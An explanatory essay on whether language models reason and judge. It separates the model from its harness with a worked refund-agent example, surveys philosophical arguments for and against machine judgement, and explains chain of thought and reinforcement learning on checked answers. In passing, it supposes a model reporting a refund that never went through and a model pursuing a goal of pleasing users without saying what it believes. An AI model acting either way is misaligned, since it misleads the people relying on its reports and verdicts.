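# Can language models reason and judge like humans? Models and the systems built around them

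## What the model does and what the software around it does

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. Such models are used in chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in agents, which carry out longer jobs such as repairing software or handling a customer's complaint. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about whether the models reason and judge as people do, and much of their evidence comes from systems that contain more than a model. When a coding agent finds a bug, for example, ordinary software has usually fetched the files that went into the model, run the tests and returned the results. Crediting the model with finding the bug therefore requires knowing what each part of the system did.

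### From probabilities to text

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical debate, a model given the text "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be" as the next token. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

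The program that picks, or "samples", each token can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common. Suppose a model has read a complaint and gives "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4. A program that always takes the most probable token accepts the complaint every time, while one that draws at random from those probabilities refuses it in about four runs out of ten. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), a paper on agent design, counts temperature and sampling strategy as part of the surrounding software. That seems right, because the network outputs only the two probabilities, so even a one-word verdict depends partly on a program outside it.

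Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's numerical weights until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text and code. The resulting base model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further, first on example prompts with good responses and then on responses that people have ranked. Many of the most advanced models go through another stage, usually reinforcement learning (training by reward), in which they learn to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The industry calls these "reasoning models", although whether they reason is still in question.

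Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a system cannot reason because it is a device for predicting tokens. They find two mistakes in this argument. It overlooks post-training, which optimises the network for things other than prediction. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. A network that got good at predicting the next line of a proof may have memorised proofs or acquired some general procedure for them, and we cannot tell which from the training objective alone. Their reply counters a quick argument against machine reasoning, but it does not show that models can reason.

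### One step of an agent

A model on its own answers one prompt and stops. It has no memory between calls and no loop, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The model can write a tool call, which is a request to search a database or run a program, but other software, called the harness, has to carry it out.

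"Harness" is a recent term, and people use it loosely. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. Hugging Face distinguishes the "scaffolding", meaning the instructions, tool descriptions and formats that the model works from, from the "harness", the program that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, but acknowledges that in many products "harness" means all of it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word this way in its documentation, where Claude Code, its coding product, is the harness and Claude is the model inside. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, finds that people also apply the word to whole products and to the test software that runs an agent through a benchmark.

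*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) gives a practical reason for dropping the distinction between scaffold and harness: in a running agent, the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents, so the two do not stay separate. This report also uses "harness" for the whole layer between the model and the world it acts on, which is usually what "scaffold" means in the literature. It uses the full name "evaluation harness" for test software.

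Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, a comparison of several models in several harnesses, offer a notation that makes the division of labour easy to follow. They write an agent as $H[M]$, a harness $H$ applied to a model $M$. Outside the agent lies an environment, such as a shop's order database, whose state at step $t$ is $e_t$ and which gives off a raw signal $x_t$. The harness also keeps a memory of its own, $\mu_t$, made up of summaries, notes and bookkeeping. With $g$ for the goal, the first half of a step runs as follows:

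$$o_t = \text{Observe}(x_t, \mu_t)$$
$$c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t)$$
$$y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

The harness converts the raw signal into an observation $o_t$ that the model can process. It then builds the context $c_t$ from the goal, the observations so far and the stored notes. This context is the model's only input at that step. The model itself only produces the proposal $y_t$, which may be plain text or a tool call.

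The second half of the step belongs to the harness entirely. Zhang and colleagues give it six functions in all, of which observing and building context are two. The others are:

- **Control:** calls the model, retries after an error, hands part of the job to another model, asks for input, or stops.
- **Govern:** checks the proposal against permissions, budgets and validation rules.
- **Act:** turns an approved proposal into an operation $a_t$ on the environment, which moves from $e_t$ to $e_{t+1}$.
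- **Update:** saves what the harness will keep, so that $\mu_t$ becomes $\mu_{t+1}$.

The result of the action comes back as the next signal, and the cycle starts again.

Much confusion about agents comes from failing to distinguish the model's proposal, $y_t$, from the executed action, $a_t$. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design. The harness may reject a proposal, repair it or pass it on, and one call to the model can lead to several actions or to none.

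"Govern" also covers two kinds of control that Gertler and colleagues prefer to separate. A sandbox limits what the agent's programs can reach, and a permission rule determines what the agent may do within those limits without asking. One can fail while the other works. For example, an agent confined to a single folder can still delete everything in it.

### A disputed refund

Suppose an online shop refunds goods that arrive damaged if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery. On 12 April, a customer writes that her coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank, that she reported it through the shop's chat in the first week, and that nobody replied. The machine arrived on 2 March, so the 30 days ended on 1 April. The shop uses an agent to handle such complaints. The agent's harness lets it look up information freely but holds any refund above €100 until a supervisor approves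 it.

| Step | What enters the record | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's instructions, the refund policy, a list of tools, the customer's complaint | Harness (the complaint is the customer's text) |
| 1 | "The deadline has passed, but she says she reported the damage earlier. Check the order." Tool call: look up order 5512 | Model |
| 1 | Delivered 2 March, signed for, price €180. Courier's note: carton dented | Harness, from the order database |
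| 2 | "See whether she made contact before 1 April." Tool call: find contacts for order 5512, 2 March to 1 April | Model |
| 2 | One chat, opened 7 March, closed after 11 minutes. No employee joined. No text saved | Harness, from the contact log |
| 3 | "The chat and the dented carton both fit her account. Treat the chat as a report." Tool call: refund €180 on order 5512 | Model |
| 3 | Held: above €100. Approved by supervisor. €180 refunded | Harness (the approval is the supervisor's) |
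| 4 | A message telling the customer that the shop has refunded €180 | Model |

At step 4 the model writes a message without a tool call. The harness treats this as the end of the job, sends the message and stops.

The refund request at step 3 is $y_3$ and the payment is $a_3$. The request goes through a comparison of two numbers and a person before the payment is made. If the payment had failed, the model might still have written its cheerful message, but the customer would not have received the money. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, makes the same distinction with a flight booking. An agent may report a booking at the end of its transcript, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

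A small change to the harness could change the outcome. If the contact search returned only chats with saved text, step 2 would find nothing, and the same model would quite likely write a refusal. It would have weighed the evidence in its context properly and still wronged the customer. A different model in the original harness might also refuse, because it treated the expired deadline as final and never searched the contacts. The customer would see the same refusal in both cases, so someone would need to check the record to tell which failure had occurred.

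Real agents keep similar records. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. In its example, the user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The model returns two items, a "reasoning" item and a "function_call" item with a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command and adds a third item, "function_call_output", that holds the file's text. Then it sends the whole list back to the model, with the new items at the end.

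Codex resends the list of earlier steps with every request, because requests are stateless and each must carry everything the model needs. The model's reasoning from step 1 can affect step 3 only because the harness sends it again. When the list grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. When an agent seems to pursue one line of thought for an hour, the harness is joining many separate runs of the model.

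### Reasoning, judgement and "the AI decided"

Reasoning here means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps on which the conclusion depends. Some philosophers set a stricter standard. On the account that Millière and Buckner take from Paul Boghossian, a reasoner must take her premises to justify her conclusion, so if language models have no beliefs or similar attitudes, they cannot reason, whatever they write. Other accounts require only a general procedure that responds to the structure of a problem, as opposed to a memorised link between an input and an output. The working definition used here does not require beliefs, but it does require that the conclusion depend on the steps. At step 3, for example, the model wrote that the chat and the carton fit the customer's account. If the model would have made the same refund request without that sentence, the request did not depend on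 it. The record is not enough to settle this, and testing it requires changing the step and running the model again.

Judgement means deciding a particular case on its evidence when no rule settles it, though people disagree about what else it requires. The refund involves both rules and judgement. A line of code in the harness applies a rule by checking whether €180 exceeds €100. But the policy doesn't specify whether an unanswered chat with no saved text counts as "reporting the damage", so somebody or something has to weigh the dented carton and the date of the chat against the customer's signature on delivery.

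A newspaper report that "the AI decided to refund the customer" could mean at least three things. If "the AI" is the model, the sentence means that the network, run on a certain context, produced a request for a refund. If it is the agent, which is the model running in its harness, the sentence means that the system looked up the order, found the chat and proposed the payment. If it is the deployed system, which also includes the shop's data, spending limit and supervisor, the sentence means that the money moved. Only the deployed system refunded the customer, and that system includes a person. If the supervisor clicks "approve" on every request without reading it, the first two readings become more plausible, even though the software hasn't changed.

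Companies switch between these meanings too. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that "Claude decides what each step requires", then explains a few lines later that models and tools together drive the loop. This does little harm in everyday use, but it does more in an argument about whether models can judge, because people then treat a success as evidence about the network when it depended on a good search tool or on a reviewer who caught the errors. They also blame the model for missing a document that the harness never put in its context. The harness's contribution to the results varies, and measurements have sometimes found severalfold differences in score for the same model in different harnesses.

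The line between model and harness is not always clear. Gertler and colleagues note that developers post-train models with particular harnesses, so a model may learn habits that suit one set of tools but not another. In some agents, Guo and colleagues add, the harness also divides work among several models, so saying "the model decided" doesn't identify which one. Some failures depend on both the model and the harness. For example, one harness may accept the format of a model's tool calls while another rejects it, so the same refund goes through in one shop and produces an error in another.

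## Whether a language model can judge at all

The shop's refund policy did not settle whether an unanswered chat with no saved text counts as reporting the damage. The shop could add a rule that opening a chat counts as a report. Then somebody would have to decide whether a chat that closed after 11 minutes, before any employee joined, was a report or an abandoned attempt at one, and a rule about abandoned chats would raise the same problem. Immanuel Kant described this regress in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He argued that applying a rule to a case takes judgement, and that if we added a second rule for applying the first, we would need judgement to apply that one too. He concluded that people can practise judgement but nobody can teach it as a set of instructions. A doctor or a judge may know all the rules of the profession and still misapply them.

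Kant argued that if applying a rule always required another rule, the regress would never end. This is a serious problem for a program whose designers try to write down every rule in advance. It is much less clearly a problem for a language model, which learns to use a word like "report" from examples, and Kant himself thought that examples sharpen judgement. A chip computes the model's output by fixed arithmetic, but it multiplies without needing a further rule for deciding whether a case counts as multiplication, much as a neuron fires without first applying the laws of chemistry. People must also apply some rules without looking up further ones. So Kant's argument shows that judging takes more than explicit instructions, but leaves open which systems can do it.

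### Commitment and stakes

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, raised a different, moral objection. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum called the question itself obscene. He granted that computers could produce judicial decisions and psychiatric assessments, and that some of these might be correct, but held that we ought not to give them such tasks because they would reach their decisions on a basis that no human being should accept. A computer has not grown up among people or lived in a body with needs, so he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns.

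This argument is mainly about what to delegate to models, and improving them does not answer it. Someone could accept that a model weighs evidence well and still insist that only a person may send another person to prison. So the argument gives little reason to deny that a model can weigh evidence.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, argues that computers lack the ability to judge. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme, he uses "reckoning" for the calculation that computers excel at, whether they run hand-written rules or learn from data. He reserves "judgment" for dispassionate, deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. He thinks computers lack the stance towards the world that judgment requires. To judge, a system has to treat its words as being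 about something that exists apart from them, and it has to matter to the system whether it gets that thing right. A reckoning system that processes the entry "tank: cracked" flawlessly has done everything it was there to do, even if the tank is intact.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), an essay on Smith's book, calls this conception "highly idealized". According to the essay, it may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but its implications for when to use AI are less clear than Smith suggests. The objection seems fair. A tired claims clerk who approves refunds to clear the queue falls well short of ethical commitment, but we would still say the clerk decided the cases, some of them correctly.

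### Seven differences between people and models

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make a more technical case against machine judgement. A model writes by sampling one token at a time, which they describe as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose links are weighted by learned probabilities. The walk mostly stays in dense regions of common phrases and familiar framings, and they think observers mistake this for a stable grasp of concepts. Raising the temperature makes the walk range more widely but does not steer it towards truth. On this account, the model produces true and false sentences by the same method, so a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement with no basis in fact, is not a malfunction. A true sentence comes out when likely wording happens to match the facts or when something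 outside the model constrains it. Larger models estimate the probabilities better, which makes them more fluent but, in the authors' view, no closer to judging.

The three researchers then divide human judgement into seven stages, pair each with a stage of the model's processing, and find a "fault line" in every pair.

| Difference | What people do | What a model does instead | An example they give |
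|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Starts from text | Reads "say that again and see what happens" as neutral |
| Parsing | Take in a situation with its people and objects | Cuts a string into tokens | "Therapist" split into "the rapist" |
| Experience | Draw on remembered events, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Draws on statistical associations between words | Treats a physical impossibility as plausible |
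| Motivation | Follow goals, emotions and values | Runs a computation that training has tuned to reduce error | Rejects harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepts torturing her for the same end |
| Causality | Reason with causes and counterfactuals | Relies on correlations in text | Does much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Always has to produce an output | Invents an answer in a confident tone |
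| Value | Make commitments that have consequences for them | Predicts the next token | Suffers nothing from its own mistakes |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the name "Epistemia" for what happens when people rely on a language model and plausible wording replaces the evaluation of a claim. Users feel that they know something without having done the work of finding out. The harm lies in skipping the evaluation, so it remains even when the answers are accurate. They distinguish Epistemia from automation bias, which is excessive trust in automated recommendations. They argue that a source can be trusted too much only if it could have deserved trust, and that a model could not, because it has no means of forming, holding or revising beliefs.

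Developers often respond to such criticism by adding components such as tools, an external memory, or a search that puts documents into the context. The paper calls these "partial mitigations rather than epistemic solutions". They may reduce some errors, but they do not create belief, understanding or accountability, and they can make Epistemia worse by making the answers more persuasive.

### Testing the premises

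Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model produces its answers by a random walk over word transitions.
2. Such a process tracks what is likely to come next in a text and has no aim at truth.
3. Judging requires an aim at truth, and also the grounding, causal understanding, self-monitoring and stakes that people bring to a decision. Models lack these.
4. Retrieval and tools change the text that a model receives without supplying what it lacks.
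5. Therefore a language model does not judge, with or without tools.

The random-walk description is accurate, but it leaves out how the network computes the probability of each next token. That probability depends on the whole context, not just the current token, so a table of word pairs would not be enough to generate the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, too many for any table, so the network has to compute the probabilities. It might do this by matching surface phrases or by comparing the date of the chat with the end of the 30 days, and the random-walk description would fit either method. *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026), a reply from July, makes the similar complaint that the probabilities depend on representations built up by many layers of the network rather than on fixed links between words.

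Next-word probabilities can describe people too. Given everything a magistrate has heard and the state of her brain, each word she might say next has some probability, and her verdict is a sequence of such words. Nobody concludes from this that she isn't judging. Anyone who argues that she judges but a model doesn't must also say what the model's computation lacks.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we know the principle on which language models work, and that it explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. He says we have no such alternative explanation for human behaviour. He would accept that a machine has general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does. But it is hard to see how any physical system could meet this standard. If neuroscientists one day explained the magistrate's verdict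 completely in terms of neurons, she would still have judged the case.

We also learn less from knowing the principle than Vannacci assumes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe a network that first memorised answers to modular addition problems, the kind of addition we do on a clock face, and later computed them by a general method under the same training objective. Vannacci's argument therefore comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against.

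#### Does training on checked answers give a model an aim at truth?

The claim that models do not aim at truth was easier to defend when developers trained them only on prediction and human ratings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that a rater's approval does not make an answer true, since raters can like a confident wrong answer. But developers also train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that has to pass tests. This training changes the model's weights to make accepted answers more likely.

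Whether this amounts to an aim depends on what an aim is. Teleosemantic theories explain what a mental state represents by why natural selection kept it. On this view, a toad's visual state represents small, dark, moving things because toads that responded to such things caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is also selection in this sense. Training adjusts the weights in a definite direction, while mutations are random, but both training and natural selection give their results a function. By that standard, a model that learned from checked answers has states whose function is to get answers right, much as a heart's function is to pump blood.

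This helps less with judgement than with mathematics. Training rewards answers that pass the check, and a weak check lets wrong answers through. The larger difficulty is that judgement is needed where no rule settles the case, and nobody can write a complete checker for such cases. No program can mark "treat the chat as a report" as simply right or wrong. The reward has to come from a person's opinion or another model's, so the evidence that a model aims at truth is weakest where judgement is most needed. Habits of checking learned in mathematics might carry over to decisions about refunds, but that needs to be shown. Even then, a heart has the function of pumping blood without caring about blood, so having a function is not the commitment that Smith asks for.

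#### Can a model withhold judgement?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a person can suspend judgement whereas a model must always answer. A model does have to produce a token, but it can still decline to give a verdict. In the refund case, it could have written that the record was inconclusive and asked for a supervisor. They would reply that "I'm not sure" is only more text, with no signal of uncertainty behind it. The fact that a model generates tokens doesn't settle this, but researchers can test it by checking whether the model expresses doubt more often in the cases it gets wrong. If it does, its words carry information about its own reliability, and the difference from people becomes one of degree. If it doesn't, the critics have a good point about that model.

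#### Do stakes matter for judgement, or only for responsibility?

The requirement that something be at stake is harder to assess, partly because "stakes" can mean several things. If it means personal consequences, a model has nothing at stake, while a person who judges badly may lose a job or a friend. But people can also judge without having anything to lose, and sometimes we insist on it. An examiner can mark anonymous papers well for a school she will never visit, and courts remove judges who stand to gain or lose from a verdict. Personal consequences matter more for responsibility than for the ability to judge. The school can dismiss a bad examiner or make her explain herself, but it can do nothing comparable to a model.

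It can also mean that the outcome matters to somebody and that whoever decides takes this into account. Judgement does involve this. A shop can refund €180 on weak evidence, but a hospital should not change a patient's dose on it, and a system that required the same amount of evidence in both cases would judge badly. The system only has to respond to how serious a mistake would be, and tests can show whether it does.

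The remaining requirement is that the judge care about getting things right. If caring means continuing to check, and dropping a convenient answer when the evidence counts against it, we can observe this in behaviour too. If it means that the system must feel that the outcome matters, the dispute is about consciousness, and good verdicts would be weak evidence either way.

### A person compared with a component

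The remaining premise is that retrieval and tools repair nothing. *Epistemological Fault Lines* itself gives some reason to doubt this, because it grants that external mechanisms can hold a model's output to the facts. The contact log did so in the refund case. Before the search, the system had only the customer's word that she had written in the first week. The search could have come back empty, but it returned a chat from 7 March. Although the log gave the model no beliefs, it let the system check whether her claim was true.

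Cabitza and Colombo build their reply on this kind of case. They accept that Epistemia is a real danger and that a model has no lived experience, no purposes of its own and no responsibility for what it writes. But they object to comparing a bare model with a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions that catch mistakes. In practice, a model is also surrounded by instructions, search tools, users and organisations, and the comparison leaves these out. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the comparison was set up. In the table's example of a threat, a person in the room hears the speaker's tone of voice, but a person who reads the transcript misses it, as the model does.

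The seven stages also have a deeper problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare cutting text into tokens with perceiving a situation to show how different they are, not to equate them. Cabitza and Colombo answer that even this comparison assumes two things of the same kind, with corresponding stages. They liken it to treating the movement of a pen as the counterpart of interpreting the legal argument written with it. The pen does a different job from the lawyer within the same activity, so it is not a worse interpreter, and studying it more closely would not tell us whether the argument is sound.

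They therefore propose to assess the whole practice, from the prompt through checking and use to responsibility for the consequences. In their example, one clinician consults a general-purpose model on its own. Another uses the same model in a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and makes the clinician verify and countersign each claim before it enters the medical record. The model may be practically identical in both settings, but the second gives people far better grounds for accepting what it writes. They argue that calling the additions mere mitigations overlooks this difference, because it measures them only by whether they give the model a mind.

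The example is persuasive, but it doesn't support the view that models judge. It places judgement in the practice, and the clinician still does most of the judging in the second clinic. We still have reason to ask what the model itself can do. Hospitals are practices with many safeguards, yet they examine each doctor individually because a careful colleague won't always be there to catch a mistake. The same reason applies to models. A fairer comparison would give a person and a model the same file and the same tools.

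### The case that models already qualify

Philosophers on the affirmative side mostly argue about belief or intelligence and reach judgement only indirectly. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model such as ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions. They think that this takes two things, internal representations of the world and dispositions to act. On representation, they collect conditions from competing philosophical theories and argue that language models satisfy all five:

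- Internal states carry information about the world. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT on nothing but lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate classifier could then read the contents of each square from the model's internal states, with an error rate of 1.7%.
- These states affect the output. When the researchers altered the states that stood for a square, the model predicted different moves.
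- The states take part in something like ordinary reasoning. When GPT-4 had to say whether an improvised object counted as a mop, it gave more weight to the object's structure and use than to the purpose behind its design, as people do.
- Relations among the states mirror relations in the world. GPT-3 saw colour codes paired with names for shades of red, and could then pair codes with names for shades of blue.
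- A process of selection produced the states, in this case training.

These results are evidence against the claim that models track only wording, though some results are stronger than others. The Othello experiment is strong because it intervened on the model's internal states, but a board game has fixed rules and is much simpler than judging whether a customer is acting in good faith. The mop experiment looked only at GPT-4's answers, and Musker and Pavlick, who ran it, did not conclude that the model builds causal models of objects.

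Goldstein and Levinstein answer the objection that text cannot connect a model to the world by pointing to indirect causes. Text about cats exists because of cats, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. A barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. They also consider the philosopher Grace Helton's requirement that a believer be able to change a belief in response to evidence. A model might seem unable to do this because its weights stay fixed after training, but they reply that models adapt to new evidence within a context. In the refund case, a model that was going to refuse could change its answer after reading the contact log, although the change would last only while the log stayed in its context.

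They are much less sure about dispositions to act. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Some behaviour in games fits this description. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. In a study they cite, ChatGPT-3 made higher offers as proposer if it had earlier played the responder, as though it had learned something from that role. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change, though it asked for less as responder after playing the proposer.

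They worry most about instability, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They suggest two possible answers. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or perhaps the model pursues one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, across its varied outputs, and does not always say what it believes.

Neither answer fully shows that a language model can judge. If every conversation is a new agent, each might judge its own case well, but a shop also needs to treat similar complaints alike. If the model's stable goal is to please, its verdicts follow the customer's wishes rather than her evidence. An appeal to hidden beliefs can explain away almost any inconsistency unless researchers find those beliefs inside the model. The simplest test is to reword the refund complaint without changing its facts, since a changed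 verdict would show that something other than the evidence decided it.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes a more confident position. It uses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's three conditions for having beliefs and desires: a system's states must be capable of being true or false (or satisfied or unsatisfied), they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must largely hold of them. The paper argues that it is hard to deny that "language agents" meet these conditions. This claim is about agents and may not apply to the model alone.

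Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the strongest claim for chatbots. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", as *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes it, holds that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, which can know, believe, desire and wonder. Their argument starts from the observation that people make sense of chatbots by attributing a network of attitudes and abilities to them. For instance, if we say that ChatGPT answered a question, we usually also assume that it understood the question and believes the answer. They think that philosophers resist this conclusion because traditional theories treat accidental features of human minds as requirements for any mind.

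That suspicion is a useful check on lists like the seven differences, some of which may describe only how people happen to judge. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees that traditional theories have human features built into them, and adds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect the same kind of assumption. But our habits of description are poor evidence on their own, because people would describe a fluent system in terms of belief whether or not it had any. Describing a system that way is worthwhile if it predicts what the system will do in new situations better than a simpler description does.

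*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), proposes assessing machines as we assess other people, by their performance on increasingly demanding tasks and without examining their internal workings. Johnson's summary for the University of California describes three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, including gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which Chen and colleagues do not require for general intelligence because few humans achieve them. They hold that leading language models already meet the first two. Practical reasoning is the ability relevant to judgement, and a good olympiad score is weak evidence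 of it because olympiad problems have settled answers.

Quattrociocchi and Capraro replied together with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They object that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody credits them with flexible reasoning for that. The three also cite an experiment in which models often rated news sources the same way people did but used different criteria.

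The pigeons are a good warning against inferring a broad ability from a narrow task, but a weaker argument against Chen and colleagues, whose evidence covers many tasks. Harder tasks would reveal the pigeons' limits. In their reply, the critics accuse Chen and colleagues of watering down the original idea of general intelligence. But the definition they cite, from Legg and Hutter in 2007, concerns an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, which is a matter of performance and not mechanism. The critics are more persuasive when they demand reliability in unfamiliar conditions and observe that current systems depend on people to set up, check and correct their work. Both reliability and this dependence are matters of degree that could change with each generation of models.

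### What each side requires

Much of the disagreement is about what judging requires, so the two sides can accept the same experiment and still draw different conclusions from it. Some of their criteria are also more testable than others.

| Criterion | Who requires it | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a rule to a case without a further rule | Kant | Verdicts on new cases that the rules leave open, and whether they follow the relevant facts |
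| Shared human life as the basis of the decision | Weizenbaum, for some decisions | None from performance, since he objects even to correct decisions |
| Commitment to the world, with something at stake | Smith; Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Whether a system keeps checking and gives up convenient answers; no agreed test for caring |
| Grounding in perception and experience | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Comparison of people and models that have the same information |
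| Causal understanding | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Cases in which the usual correlation points to the wrong answer |
| Noticing uncertainty and withholding judgement | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Whether expressed doubt tracks error, and whether the model holds back when key evidence is missing |
| Behaviour that the known mechanism cannot explain | Vannacci, for general intelligence | Unclear for any physical system |
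| Internal states that represent the world and affect output | Goldstein and Levinstein; *AI Wellbeing* | Reading and altering a model's internal states |
| Stable dispositions to act | Goldstein and Levinstein, for belief and desire | The same case in different words; strategies across varied games |
| Behaviour that invites a whole network of attitudes | Cappelen and Dever | Whether attributing beliefs predicts behaviour in new situations |
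| Broad, expert-level performance | Chen and colleagues, for general intelligence | Unfamiliar tasks in many fields, including practical ones without settled answers |
| A practice that keeps claims open to checking and assigns responsibility | Cabitza and Colombo | Whether users can trace sources, catch errors and find out who answers for them |

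## How a model reasons within one answer

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but her method is unsound because it would also wrongly turn 36/64 into 3/4. If she then tells her teacher that she divided the top and bottom by 16, she describes a sound method she did not use. We can also ask whether a language model's answer is right, whether the process behind it is sound, and whether the model used the process it describes. These questions are easiest to study when a model writes a single answer without tools, because the only steps are those in its text and those inside the network.

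### What written steps add

Current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to compute each token. Each layer can build on the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many calculations the network can do in sequence before it produces the next token. Wider layers let the network do more calculations in parallel but don't raise this limit.

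A model can get around this limit by writing out its steps. Each token it writes goes into the first layer on the next run, so a result from the top layer becomes an input to the first. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a model's depth alone limits how many serial computations it can do when it answers immediately, and writing $T$ steps raises that limit to $T$.

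Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, use a task that shows why this helps. The model gets a starting number $C_0$ and two lists, $A$ and $B$, and repeats one operation:

$$C_{i+1} = A_i C_i + B_i$$

Suppose the starting number is 4, the first list is 2, −1, 3 and the second is −5, 7, −6. A chain of thought might read:

> 2 × 4 − 5 = 3
>
> −1 × 3 + 7 = 4
>
> 3 × 4 − 6 = 6
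>
> The answer is 6.

Each line needs one multiplication and one addition, and starts from the result of the line above. A network might manage three such steps in its layers without writing anything. Working through 300 one at a time would take far more steps than it has layers, but with a chain of thought it can handle the extra steps by writing more lines.

Theorists have worked out how much a chain of thought adds. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought fall within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. With a long enough chain, transformers can solve problems in classes that are probably much larger. With an unlimited chain, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proofs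 use the text as the machine's memory, and the model carries out one step of the machine at a time. But the chain has to grow with the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds more. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

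Extra tokens can also help when they have no meaning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Because the model writes the same dot whatever it has just calculated, the dots can't pass on results as the lines of arithmetic do. They allow more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of them. Still, the study means that better answers after a long chain of thought don't prove that the model followed the steps it wrote.

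### Training on checkable answers

In 2022, researchers found that models answered simple logic and mathematics problems better when the prompt included worked examples or told them to think step by step. Reasoning models write out such steps without being told to, because they were trained by reinforcement learning on answers that were checked.

In this training, the model writes several attempts at each problem and a program marks the final answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model with a version called group relative policy optimization, which scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

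$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In the simplest case, $r_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $G$ is the number of attempts. If two attempts out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then updates the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts, including the chain of thought, more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper sceptical of reasoning models, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) credit this kind of training with raising R1's performance to the level of OpenAI's o1.

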